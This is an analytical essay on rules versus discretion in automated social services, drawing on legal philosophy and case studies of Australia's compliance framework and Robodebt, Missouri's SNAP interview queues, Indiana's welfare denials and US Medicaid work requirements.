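# Procedural compliance and ethical judgement in AI-assisted social services

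## Rules, discretion and software in social services

Social services are the public agencies that decide who gets money, care, housing or protection. Benefits officials decide whether a claimant qualifies for a payment and when to stop it. Others decide how many hours of home care a disabled person receives, which family moves up a housing list, and whether a phone call about a child warrants a visit. Software now does some of this work, and in a few large programmes it produces most of the decisions without an official looking at the case.

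The law gives social services agencies two sorts of instruction. Some are if-then rules, such as paying a parent a set amount if the child is under 18. Others name a goal, such as a child's welfare, and leave the result to an official. That official then has discretion, meaning the authority (from the law, or just from long practice) to choose between outcomes in a case. Legislatures use both because they want the same facts to produce the same payment in every office, but know they cannot foresee every household's circumstances.

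An official can handle a case through procedural compliance or ethical judgement. Procedural compliance means doing what the written rule, form or workflow requires, whatever the result in that case. Ethical judgement means deciding what ought to be done for a particular person by weighing all the morally relevant facts, including those no rule lists. The two approaches lead to the same decision in most cases, and the hard cases are those where they lead to different decisions.

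### Why a sensible rule misfires

Ana is an invented claimant who lives with her children in a refuge for people who have left violent homes. Her benefit pays for their place there, and to keep the benefit she must attend appointments about finding work. A fifth missed appointment stops the payment unless the claimant has a listed excuse, such as illness or a funeral. Ana has just missed an appointment for the fifth time and has no listed excuse. If the payment stops, she and her children will lose their place in the refuge.

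The rule has a sensible purpose. The legislature cares about whether claimants are willing to look for work, and missed appointments are a measurable proxy for unwillingness. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Schauer (1991) explains why any such rule gets some cases wrong. A rule is a generalisation with a justification behind it. It is over-inclusive when it catches cases outside that justification, and under-inclusive when it misses cases the justification covers. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog and, read literally, admits a bear. A minimum driving age of sixteen also errs in both directions, as does the appointments rule, which lets through a claimant who attends every meeting but never applies for a job.

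Ana's case is slightly different. She may have missed the appointments through disorganisation, in which case the rule caught exactly the behaviour it was meant to catch. The result looks wrong because of the refuge, which has nothing to do with job-seeking. Schauer allows that a result can be wrong by the rule's own purpose, or wrong once the decision-maker counts everything else that ought to count. An exception here is a case of either kind, where following the rule would defeat its purpose or do unjustified harm. Longer lists of excuses will not get rid of exceptions, because even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly can apply in circumstances that nobody imagined when drafting it.

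*Of equity*, a chapter of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, gives the classic account of what to do about this. Laws are general, but on some matters no general statement is correct. The lawgiver therefore writes what holds in most cases, knowing that it will fail in others. Aristotle attributes the failure to the variety of human action, not to the law or the lawgiver. Equity corrects the law in these cases. The person deciding does what the lawgiver would have done if present, and would have written into the law had the case come to mind. Aristotle compares equity to the lead ruler that masons on Lesbos used, which bent to fit each stone. For Ana, equity means asking what the legislature would have said if someone had asked it about the refuge.

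Letting officials decide when to set a rule aside gives them a lot of power. A police officer who may ticket anyone driving above 55 miles an hour has few opportunities to abuse that power, but an officer told to "ensure safe driving" has many more. Schauer's main argument for rules starts from this risk. Officials who can set a rule aside will correct some unjust results and create others, because they will sometimes misjudge what justice requires. The total number of errors is what matters, so a procedure that produces six mistakes in a thousand cases is better than one that produces ten, even if everybody can see the six. Schauer has some sympathy for the view that people overestimate official error, and does not claim that rules always lead to fewer mistakes, because that depends on who the officials are.

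Rules also let a claimant find out in advance what will happen, and they give an official who dislikes the claimant's accent less chance to act on it. Schmidt and Scott (2021) warn in *Regulatory discretion* that discretion puts the uniform application of fairness and equality norms at risk. Equal treatment is not a straightforward benefit of rules, though. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, an article about precedent in the courts, points out that identical cases are rare, and it argues for binding decision-makers on grounds of stability, predictability and constraint instead. A rule that stops payments both to Ana and to a claimant with savings and a spare room treats them equally only if the refuge is irrelevant to the decision.

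Officials can take a position between applying a rule blindly and reopening every case, and Schauer thinks this is how American law actually treats its rules. The official follows the rule unless there is a very strong reason not to, and takes only "a glimpse, a peek" to see whether the file contains an obvious one, rather than searching for it. A benefits officer working this way would stop most payments at the fifth missed appointment without much thought, but would pause on seeing the word "refuge". This approach takes little time and keeps most of the value of having a rule, but it requires somebody to look at each file.

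### The frontline worker

For most of the twentieth century, discretion in social services lay with frontline workers, such as the caseworkers, social workers, assessors and call-takers who deal with people directly. The standard account of their work is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which calls them "street-level bureaucrats", a term that also covers teachers and police officers. The book argues that these workers make policy, because their decisions, routines and shortcuts for getting through the caseload add up to what the public receives, whatever the statute provides.

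More rules do not necessarily reduce workers' discretion. Welfare regulations in the United States were so numerous and changed so often that workers could follow only the basic ones and chose which of the others to apply. Lipsky expected discretion to survive mainly because some situations are too complicated to reduce to a set format and some tasks require a person to observe another person and respond. He added that discretion bolsters workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker.

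Two of Lipsky's examples show that staff can use discretion to help people or to discriminate against them. American veterans' hospitals could treat outpatients only if they were awaiting admission. Doctors who thought this restriction medically wrong apparently put patients on the pre-admission list without expecting to admit them, so that they could treat them. After the hospitals opened an outpatient programme, the list at one of them fell from 122 patients to 73 within five months. In Boston, the housing authority adopted a rule in 1968 to integrate its projects racially, under which applicants would get offers only from the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Staff who wanted to keep favouring elderly, poor white applicants told them how to qualify as emergencies, while other people's files went missing. The integration plan failed, and the staff's use of discretion helped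 keep public housing segregated. Anyone who argues for discretion has to accept that it can be used in both ways.

Some researchers think this picture makes discretion look too much like one person's whim. Petersen, Christensen and Hildebrandt (2020), in *The Role of Discretion in the Age of Automation*, studied child protection in Denmark and found that social workers reached decisions together, through consultation and skill. They were criticising a 2018 agreement by the Danish government to write "digital-ready" laws, which replace "subjective" criteria with "objective" ones so that software can apply them. Their finding is a fair correction to the idea that decisions made without rules depend on an individual's mood. It does less to address the worry about prejudice, since colleagues can share prejudices.

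### From the frontline to the system designer

The Dutch student grants office had already begun to hand decisions to computers when Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to abandon decisions about people to machines and programmed formats. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change. Officials there had once known their students personally and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. They also gave young women smaller grants on the theory that women could sew their own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for university. Computers came in during the 1960s to store records and print letters. Each automated step forced the office to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s officials could do little except accept or reject what the computer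 proposed, and in practice they accepted it. After a new law in 1986, staff merely typed in the forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student lodged an objection.

According to Bovens and Zouridis, discretion moved in this process to the software designers, policy lawyers and IT experts who design the system, and who must define every vague term before a program can use it. In the student grants system, they had to turn the law on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their reading. A designer's misreading of a rule affects everyone the rule is applied to, rather than one caseworker's caseload, and the designer meets none of these people.

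Software can calculate a grant without being swayed by whether the applicant came by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research by Groothuis and Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors came where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily. The drawback is what Bovens and Zouridis call digital rigidity. Facts that matter for justice in the individual case get lost when the case is entered into the computer, and the result can be as arbitrary as an official's bias, though for the opposite reason. Their remedies include the hardship clause, a legal provision that lets an official set a rule aside when its effect would be unreasonably harsh.

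*Automated Discretion*, an update by Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), reports that the Dutch child benefit agency made 77 percent of its decisions by computer in 2014. The rest went to civil servants because the system had flagged possible fraud or because the case crossed a border and data were missing, and neither criterion tests for hardship. The managers of these systems saw individual judgement as a disruption and avoided it where they could. Staff could not delete some errors and could only attach a note saying that the entry was wrong.

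Proponents of the thesis apply it to agencies that make decisions in bulk under if-then rules set by law, and they do not extend it to social work. Even in those agencies, officials who can no longer choose the outcome can sometimes still choose what information to enter. Zouridis and colleagues report a dissenting study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that technology had hidden frontline discretion rather than moved it.

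### Three kinds of system

Dutch child benefit runs on a rule-coded system, software that applies eligibility or penalty rules as fixed if-then steps, without learning from data. In principle, anyone can open such a program and find the line that stops a payment, but the Dutch systems had been extended piece by piece for so long that Zouridis and colleagues found the decision rules virtually untraceable, even for the agencies' own IT experts.

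A risk score is a number, usually learned from past cases, that estimates how likely a bad outcome is. Danish job centres have one for long-term unemployment, and a county in Pennsylvania uses another to screen reports of child maltreatment. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) describes discussions with caseworkers who struggled to understand the Danish score. Unlike a rule, a score does not by itself determine what happens to anyone. An agency must also set a threshold, the score at which the system triggers or recommends a set action. The threshold is a rule, and like any other rule it can cover cases it should not and miss cases it should cover. The score adds another problem, because a person's situation may have features that nobody encoded.

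The newest software in social services is the language model, an AI system trained on text that can summarise, answer questions and, when given tools, carry out tasks. Carey and Singh (2026), in *The problem of AI use in social work with children and families*, describe British social workers using language models to transcribe conversations, write up case records and answer queries. They argue that ethics has too many unresolved questions to supply the unequivocal guidance that AI systems require. The argument is strong against rule-coded systems, because a program needs a definite condition at every branch. It is weaker against language models, which will produce an answer from an instruction as loose as "take hardship into account", though the answer may not be a good one.

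### Four ways software can force a procedure

Suppose the law lets an official spare Ana. Her payment can still stop, for any of four reasons.

The software may omit the discretionary step. A program might count five missed appointments, find no listed excuse and stop the payment, even though the statute gives an official the power to do otherwise. The official never takes Schauer's quick glimpse at the file, because the process has no step for it. This omission can be unintentional, since a power to consider "all the circumstances" is hard to write as an if-then step, and a legislature can add such a power years after the software was designed. Australia's automated cancellations of jobseekers' payments are a real example of the omission.

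Even when a worker does look at the case, the form may have no field for the decisive fact. Ana has told her caseworker that she is living in a refuge. The screen offers a menu of reasons for missing an appointment, but living in a refuge is a reason not to impose the penalty, which the menu does not cover. The caseworker can type a note that no later step uses, or can lie, much as the veterans' doctors did, by ticking "illness". The lie saves Ana's place, but it leaves a false record, and the designers never learn that their menu was too short.

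A third possibility is that the worker may depart from the system's proposal, but doing so takes extra work and carries personal risk. The proposal is a default, the outcome that takes effect unless someone acts to change it, and a decision to depart from it is an override. Say that sparing Ana takes a written justification, a supervisor's signature and half an hour, while stopping her payment takes nothing. If she then misses a sixth appointment, the file names the caseworker who spared her. The caseworker is still allowed to override, but Lipsky's workers coped with heavy caseloads by finding shortcuts, and accepting the default is the easiest. The Dutch grant officials who pressed the button were still formally responsible for assessing every application.

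A language model can complete the procedure even when the record contains facts that might justify an exception. Suppose the agency has instructed a model to apply the attendance policy without exceptions, and Ana's case notes mention the refuge. The model may summarise this accurately in one paragraph and draft the cancellation letter in the next. The agency could have a decent reason for its instruction, since a model that grants exceptions to whoever pleads most fluently would reintroduce favouritism. But if the agency instead instructed the model to refer possible exceptions to a person, someone would consider the refuge before Ana's payment stopped.

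## Automatic penalties for missed appointments, interviews and forms

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018, is a penalty system much like the one that threatens Ana. Between April 2022 and July 2024 its software cancelled the payments of 964 people, although the law required an official to consider each person's circumstances first. The framework applies to people on unemployment payments and some parenting payments, who must agree to a job plan, apply for a set number of jobs and attend appointments. Private companies known as providers set most of these tasks and record who fails to do them. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the computer system. Another agency, Services Australia, makes the payments and imposes the penalties.

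### Demerits, zones and penalties

Everyone starts in the Green Zone. A person who misses a task without a reason the provider accepts as valid gets a demerit and moves to the Warning Zone. At the third demerit, the provider interviews the person to check whether the tasks are suitable. At the fifth, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If it finds the person incapable of meeting the requirements, the demerits go back to zero. Otherwise, the person enters the Penalty Zone. There, the first missed task without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. A person leaves the Penalty Zone after three months without a missed task.

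Few people on these payments can live on savings for four weeks. In 2025 the main unemployment payment was between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight for most people, and one estimate of the poverty line for a single adult was A$978.

People have more chances to explain themselves under the framework than under Ana's rule. The list of acceptable excuses is open-ended and includes illness, domestic violence and unsafe housing, so a provider could have excused Ana long before her fifth demerit. An official also speaks to the person before imposing a penalty, and the fault arose after that conversation.

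### From "must" to "may"

The power to cancel comes from section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. Until 8 April 2022, the section said that an official "must" reduce or cancel the payment of a person who had persistently missed tasks without a reasonable excuse. An amendment then changed "must" to "may". According to the memorandum that accompanied the bill, officials needed to be able to withhold a penalty when it would have no practical effect or was "otherwise not the appropriate response". Its example was someone who misses a morning appointment and turns up later the same day.

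From then on, an official who rejected a person's excuse still had to decide whether cancelling the payment was the right response. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the first of two reports by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, reports that officials did not make this decision. They asked about the excuse and, if it was not good enough, recorded a failure on the computer, which immediately cancelled the payment. The software had no step for deciding whether to cancel.

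A person was therefore involved in these cancellations, but considered only the excuse and had no occasion to ask whether a family would lose its home if the payment stopped.

DEWR later counted 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people. (The figure of 9,642 that sometimes appears is 964 followed by a footnote mark.) DEWR paused cancellations under the section on 4 July 2024. After that date, another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically under a different provision, section 42AM. DEWR did not pause cancellations under that provision until 24 September.

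The software worked in the same way before and after the amendment. Someone whose payment it cancelled on 7 April 2022, before the amendment, lost the money lawfully and falls outside the group that DEWR later compensated, but was no better able to pay the rent than someone in the same circumstances whose payment it cancelled afterwards. The number of unlawful cancellations is therefore a poor guide to how many people the framework treated unjustly, because it leaves out almost four years in which the law itself did not allow for judgement.

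### Why the agencies missed it

DEWR's officials wanted the amendment to give better legal support to existing practice, such as restoring a payment quickly when a good excuse emerged after the cancellation. They did not think they were creating a new discretion, and they planned no changes to the process. DEWR's policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automated cancellations worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording would do. The lawyers later explained, correctly, that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions", but they had not asked whether the decisions were automated.

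Services Australia nearly caught the problem. Its staff saw a draft of the bill in April 2021, asked what removing "must" would mean and said it was "critically important" to discuss this. The two agencies met four days later. DEWR wrote afterwards that the bill would support existing processes and that the official guide would stay the same, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

Neither agency's quality checks were likely to find the error. DEWR tested new versions of the software against its business rules, the written specification of what the program should do. Nobody had changed that part of the specification, so a program that cancelled payments immediately would pass. Services Australia checked samples of decisions against the legislation, but its checkers also believed that automatic cancellation was lawful. Even thorough testing of a rule-coded system in this way can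 miss an error that comes from the agency's own misreading of the law.

Frontline staff worked from the unchanged guidance. An official who had read the amended Act and wanted to spare someone a penalty would apparently have had to record a reasonable excuse that did not exist.

The software had other faults. Two early errors kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long, and the repairs caused a third error, which imposed 99 wrong penalties on 73 people. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the system and concluded in June 2025 that it could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

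Outside lawyers noticed the unlawful cancellations in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted that the right course was unclear in September 2023, but thought DEWR knew enough to act by March, and concluded that DEWR had chosen to leave the risk with job seekers. The criticism seems fair, because DEWR could have reversed a mistaken pause within days, whereas a person who goes four weeks without income may lose their home.

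Parliament had foreseen some of this danger, and the same 2022 Act required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a binding set of safeguards covering natural justice, human rights and freedom from bias. The Act set no deadline. DEWR prepared a draft, then held it back after the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated debt-collection scheme, so that the framework could match rules planned for the whole government. In September 2026 DEWR was still consulting the public on a draft.

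### How often judgement would have mattered

DEWR's first compensation exercise gives a rough idea of how many people the missing decision harmed. DEWR's policy was to compensate people whose payments would have continued if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people, about two in three, averaging roughly A$1,440 each. The true share could be lower, because officials reviewing old files after a scandal may be more generous than officials working through a queue of calls. Even if half of those 651 people would have lost their payments anyway, using the discretion would have changed the result in about a third of cases.

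*Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report on the framework, found that 46 percent of the people affected were First Nations people, who made up 16 percent of those using the providers' services. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or a drug or alcohol dependency. The appointment rules were the same for everyone but much harder for some people to follow.

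Problems were also common before anyone reached the final penalty. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 missed tasks that providers had reported for people in the Penalty Zone. After talking to the person, it rejected 27 percent of the reports, or about 4,900. The most common reasons were medical conditions and confusion about what the person had to do or when. In three months of 2024, it found that 51 percent of the people it assessed could not meet the requirements their providers had set.

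Phoning the person catches many mistakes, but it works much better for some people than for others. In the interviews that the Ombudsman examined, the outcome depended most on how well job seekers could argue their own case and how willing they were to describe their lives to an official they had never met. Providers' notes about people's circumstances were thin and generic. If a woman does not want to tell a stranger about violence at home, her file will look like that of someone with no problems. Letting the official spare her a penalty will not help unless the official learns about the violence.

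A person in the Penalty Zone loses access to the payment as soon as a provider reports a missed task, and must explain the absence to get it back. People in the other zones have five business days to explain before their payments are suspended. The people closest to losing their income are therefore suspended immediately, including the 27 percent whose reports Services Australia later rejected. The Ombudsman recommended giving them the same five days.

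The Ombudsman also judged the compensation exercise unfair. DEWR decided from its own files who had suffered a loss, then left anyone who disagreed to find evidence from up to three years earlier. People who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim. Services Australia was still sending letters in February 2025 warning that the next missed task could lead to cancellation, months after DEWR had stopped those cancellations.

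### The return of penalties

The Point (2026), an Australian news site, reported that in December 2025 the government announced A$44 million for repairs to the framework, some compensation and, above all, "human decision-makers". DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) promised that officials would consider the risk of homelessness and any experience of family violence before reducing or cancelling a payment. In August 2026 Duggan, the head of the department, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that penalties under section 42AF(2) would stay paused until those safeguards were ready, probably in the first quarter of 2027.

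Two other parts of the framework resumed on 26 October 2026. One suspends payments to people who refuse a job. The other, under section 42AM, cancels the payments of people who do not get back in touch within four weeks of a suspension. DEWR had paused these cancellations because the software counted from the wrong date and gave people about two days too few. Programmers could correct that error, but the penalties that depend on discretion will take longer to restore because they need officials with the time and training to exercise that discretion.

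DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* sets out a second, larger round of compensation. It covers four-week cancellations made between December 2020 and the end of 2025. It also covers cancellations since April 2022 for refusing or losing a job, where the official may not have used discretion properly. DEWR began inviting claims in October 2026. A written statement will usually be enough to recover the missing payments, while other losses above A$250 need evidence. People can claim for both in one application, which meets one of the Ombudsman's objections. They must still apply, and DEWR will not pay for stress or humiliation alone.

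DEWR has a reasonable case for the framework. Its stated aims are to penalise only people who persistently miss their tasks without good reason and to protect the most vulnerable. Fewer than a thousand people reached the final penalty in 27 months, out of a caseload of roughly 700,000. Parliament decided that unemployed people should look for work in return for their payments, and Duggan argues that the department is responsible for running its systems within the law as enacted. There is also a case for holding providers to tight rules. When DEWR checked the missed tasks that providers had recorded against people heading for the Penalty Zone, it removed 19 percent of them, so giving providers more discretion could make matters worse.

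The Ombudsman doubts the purpose of the penalties as well as the software. Australian unemployment is close to the level economists expect even in a healthy economy, which means many job seekers will not find lasting work however hard they try. A missed appointment is also weak evidence of a lack of effort, because many people who miss one turn out to be ill or confused about the time. This weakens a possible defence of the framework, that it penalises people for not trying rather than for failing to find a job.

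Welfare groups want the government to abolish the framework. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) and four other organisations pointed out in a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, that suspensions had continued throughout the pause. The Centre had earlier reported, citing DEWR data, that providers' suspension notices rose from 504,000 in one quarter to 618,000 in the next while the Ombudsman was investigating. Economic Justice Australia, a co-signatory, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally. That is hundreds of times the number affected by the missing discretion, but it may overstate the harm, since some of these people would have missed the correct deadline too.

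### Missouri's interview line

In Australia an official spoke to the person but could not act on everything that mattered, while in Missouri thousands of people seeking food aid could not reach an official at all. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, helps about 42 million Americans a month buy food. Applicants must complete an interview within 30 days of applying and another when they renew, usually every 6 to 12 months. The interview is sensible because it lets a caseworker check who lives in the household, explain the complicated definitions and ask for missing documents.

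Missouri had federal permission not to schedule these interviews. Instead, it sent applicants a letter telling them to ring a call centre, and denied their applications if they did not complete an interview in time. Mary Holmes, who is disabled and was trying to get her food aid back, learned she was number 692 in the queue. She waited four hours without reaching anyone, according to *Missouri judge denies state’s request to dismiss federal SNAP lawsuit*, a news report republished by the National Center for Law and Economic Justice, whose lawyers represent her.

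Holmes and others sued in 2022. In *Holmes v. Knodell* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri ruled that the state was violating federal food-aid law and disability law. The judge found that the state had also violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes away something a person is entitled to. Nearly half of Missouri's denials were for procedural reasons, such as a missed interview, rather than because of the applicant's income or household. The judge said the missed interviews resulted directly from the state's failure to provide a working system.

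Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to explain how this process produced arbitrary results even though none of its rules was obviously unreasonable. Call centres often plan staffing with a formula called Erlang-A, which assumes that a caller who hangs up does not call back. The assumption suits a business whose customers can go elsewhere, but people who need food aid have no other programme to call, so they redial.

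Callers abandoned 32 percent of the calls that got into Missouri's interview queue. As a simplified example, suppose that 32 percent of callers hang up each time and that all of them call again. A hundred applicants would then make 100 calls, followed by 32 more, then about 10 more, and so on, for a total of 100/(1 − 0.32), or about 147 calls. A manager who hired enough staff for 100 calls would have far too few. The queue would lengthen, a larger share of callers would hang up, and more of them would redial.

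Daw and colleagues call this endogenous congestion, because the queue generates some of the calls. Their model also includes people who ring again with extra documents and people who return for their renewal interview. To keep the mathematics manageable, they treat calls as a continuous flow, which is a good approximation when there are many callers and many staff. They fit the model to figures from the court case. An agency can use it to estimate the average wait and the share of applicants it will deny for missing the interview, and how both would change if it hired people or shortened calls.

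Daw and colleagues call the result emergent arbitrariness. Two applicants with the same income and number of children can get different decisions because one of them rang at a quieter hour or was able to stay on the phone. Missouri had no bad rule in its software that a court could order it to delete, and the agency estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff. Daw and colleagues calculate that it could get the same improvement with fewer new staff if it also shortened calls or made renewals less frequent. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the basic mechanism requires only that people redial.

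Letting applicants choose when to call for an interview can help them. Daw and colleagues cite a field experiment in Los Angeles in which flexible, on-demand interviews raised approvals by 6 percent. Missouri used a similar system but had too few people to answer the phone. The arrangement saved staff from scheduling interviews but left applicants responsible for delays they could not control.

Long phone waits continued after the ruling. In March 2025 the average wait for an interview was just under 50 minutes, and callers hung up about 15,000 times after waiting an average of 37 minutes, according to NCLEJ's *Federal court orders Missouri to take action to improve SNAP*. In May 2025 the judge ordered specific improvements. KCUR's *Missouri is still illegally denying food assistance despite court order* (2025) quotes the judge saying that Missourians in poverty "have gone hungry" because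 of hurdles the state knew about. Missouri appealed, and Courthouse News Service's *Missouri resists SNAP reforms at Eighth Circuit* describes the state's lawyers arguing against the ordered changes.

### Indiana and "failure to cooperate"

Indiana had similar problems more than a decade earlier. In 2006 the state hired IBM, under a ten-year contract worth more than a billion dollars, to modernise applications for food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Call centres, online forms and a central document-scanning office replaced much of the work of local caseworkers, who had each known the cases of the families assigned to them. When a document went missing or an applicant missed a telephone appointment, the state could deny the application or end the benefit for "failure to cooperate".

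"Failing to cooperate" suggests that a person refuses to help the agency establish the facts. Indiana treated a missing document as a refusal, even though the scanning office could have lost it. Omega Young of Evansville missed an appointment to renew her Medicaid in 2008 because she was in hospital with cancer. She had called to explain, but the state still cut off her insurance for failing to cooperate. She died on 1 March 2009 and won her appeal the next day. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks tells her story in *Automating Inequality* (2018) and reports that Indiana denied more than a million applications between 2006 and 2008, 54 percent more than in the previous three years. The new system only began operating in October 2007, so it cannot explain the whole increase.

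Indiana cancelled the contract in 2009 and brought back more local contact with caseworkers. In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that the state's denial notices were too vague about what the applicant had failed to provide. The court still allowed the state to deny applications for failure to cooperate. Agencies need a rule like this because they cannot keep an application open forever for someone who never replies. But it can only be fair if someone checks whether the applicant or the agency is responsible for the missing information.

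### Medicaid work checks from January 2027

A much larger set of automated checks is about to begin. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a federal law of July 2025, makes states impose work requirements on many adults aged 19 to 64 who get Medicaid through the program's expansion to people slightly above the poverty line. States must start by 1 January 2027 unless the federal government gives them more time. Each month, a person must work, volunteer or train for a total of 80 hours, study at least half-time, or earn at least what 80 hours at the federal minimum wage would pay.

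The Act tells states to check reliable data they can already access, such as payroll records and medical claims, before asking people for paperwork. This is the best argument for automating the checks. A person whose employer reports wages electronically may never have to fill in a form, and software can confirm thousands of such cases without anyone waiting on a phone line. Supporters of the requirement also argue that adults who can work should do so in return for public insurance, and that this protects the programme for those who cannot.

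Software will recognise some exemptions more easily than others. The Act exempts parents of children aged 13 or under, pregnant women, people who already meet the food-aid work rules and the "medically frail". A state can often find a child's age in its own files. Medical frailty is harder to identify. For some conditions, the exemption depends on how badly the condition limits a person's life, and a diagnosis code on a hospital bill is only a proxy for that. Someone who has not seen a doctor will have no code. Payroll data will not show cash jobs or volunteering, and state files may not show that someone looks after a disabled parent every afternoon.

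States may also make short-term exceptions for hospital stays, long journeys for medical treatment, and counties with a declared disaster or very high unemployment. The Act contains no general hardship clause. Ana would probably be exempt if one of her children were 13 or under, but living in a refuge would not be enough on its own.

Arkansas tried a similar policy, a work requirement for Medicaid, in 2018 and used data to exempt most people automatically. The rest had to report their hours, at first only through a website. About 18,000 people lost their insurance within months, before a federal judge stopped the policy in 2019. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed people in the affected age group for *Medicaid Work Requirements* (2019) and found no increase in employment. More than 95 percent of those subject to the policy appeared either to meet the requirement already or to qualify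 for an exemption. Many had not heard of the policy or were unsure whether it applied to them.

The new law gives people more protection than Arkansas did. If a state cannot confirm that a person meets the requirement, it must send a notice and allow 30 days for the person to prove compliance or claim an exemption. After that, the state denies the application or ends the insurance by default. Someone who is too ill to open the letter, or who cannot get through on the phone to ask about it, can lose coverage despite qualifying for an exemption.

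## Fixed calculations with no way to make an exception

Omega Young lost her insurance because the state's records showed a missed appointment. People who miss no appointments can also lose money when an agency calculates what it owes them in a way that does not fit how they live.

Every benefit calculation rests on assumptions about how people earn and spend. An agency may spread a year's wages evenly over the year, assume one payday a month, or treat a missing receipt as proof that a family never paid for childcare. These assumptions save the agency from asking everyone for details, and they don't harm people whose circumstances match them. For anyone else, the result can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

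Australia, Britain and the Netherlands all used fixed calculations that allowed no exceptions in the 2010s. The Australian calculation was unlawful. The British one followed a regulation exactly, and the Dutch tax authority applied a strict reading of the law that the country's highest administrative court had approved.

### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and aimed to recover overpaid benefits. The amount of an unemployment or student payment depends on what the person earns each fortnight. The tax office's records come from employers and show only total earnings for a longer period, often a whole year. To compare these records with the income people had reported, the Department of Human Services divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method known as income averaging. If the averaged income was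 higher than the reported income, the computer recorded a possible overpayment.

For example, a woman might earn A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, for a total of A$13,000, and then lose her job. From January to June she claims unemployment benefit, truthfully reports no income and receives the full amount. The program divides the A$13,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and so counts her as earning A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights for which she reported no income.

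The income test turns this into a debt. In 2013, as Klapdor explains in *Raising the allowance income free area*, a claimant could earn A$62 a fortnight without losing any benefit. The payment then fell by 50 cents for each dollar up to A$250 and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$500 a fortnight therefore reduces the payment by A$244 (A$94 plus A$150). Over 13 fortnights, the woman appears to owe A$3,172, and the department's 10 percent penalty on debts brings the total to about A$3,490, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income from July to December, but she claimed no benefit then, so that error does not reduce the debt.

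Deanna Amato, whose test case led the government to admit that the method was unlawful, worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study. The department averaged her wages over the whole year.

Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn about the same every fortnight, but few claimants did. Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. In an Austaxpolicy article, he reports that among claimants with earnings, only about 5 percent of those on the main unemployment benefit and below 3 percent of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year. Governments had encouraged irregular earnings by amending the law more than 20 times since 1980 to get claimants to take up part-time and casual work.

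### Who had to disprove the debts

Recovering overpayments is a legitimate aim, and officials working by hand could not keep up. Data matching had been producing about 300,000 mismatches a year, of which staff reviewed about 20,000. They treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate, so they checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for detailed pay records.

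Under Robodebt, a mismatch became a debt unless the claimant explained it. The Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), reports that people had to account for wages from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months and some employers had closed. It also reports that the department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off its letters so that people would have to reply online.

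In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. The department could therefore expect the default, an averaged debt, to apply to most of the others, including people who had moved house and never saw the letter. Replying did not always prevent averaging. Some people logged on and correctly confirmed their annual total, without any warning that the department would average it. By late January 2017, 76 percent of the people who had been through the online system had debts based on averaging.

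From September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its staff had previously reviewed in a year. Justice Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, put the unlawful debts claimed from about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. The government collected roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from their benefits and tax refunds. Some people went without food. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, referred to many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt.

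### Why the scheme lasted four years

The government had legal advice against averaging income before the practice began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that the law required officials to look at actual fortnightly income. A minute to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal sent to Cabinet weeks later said no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging.

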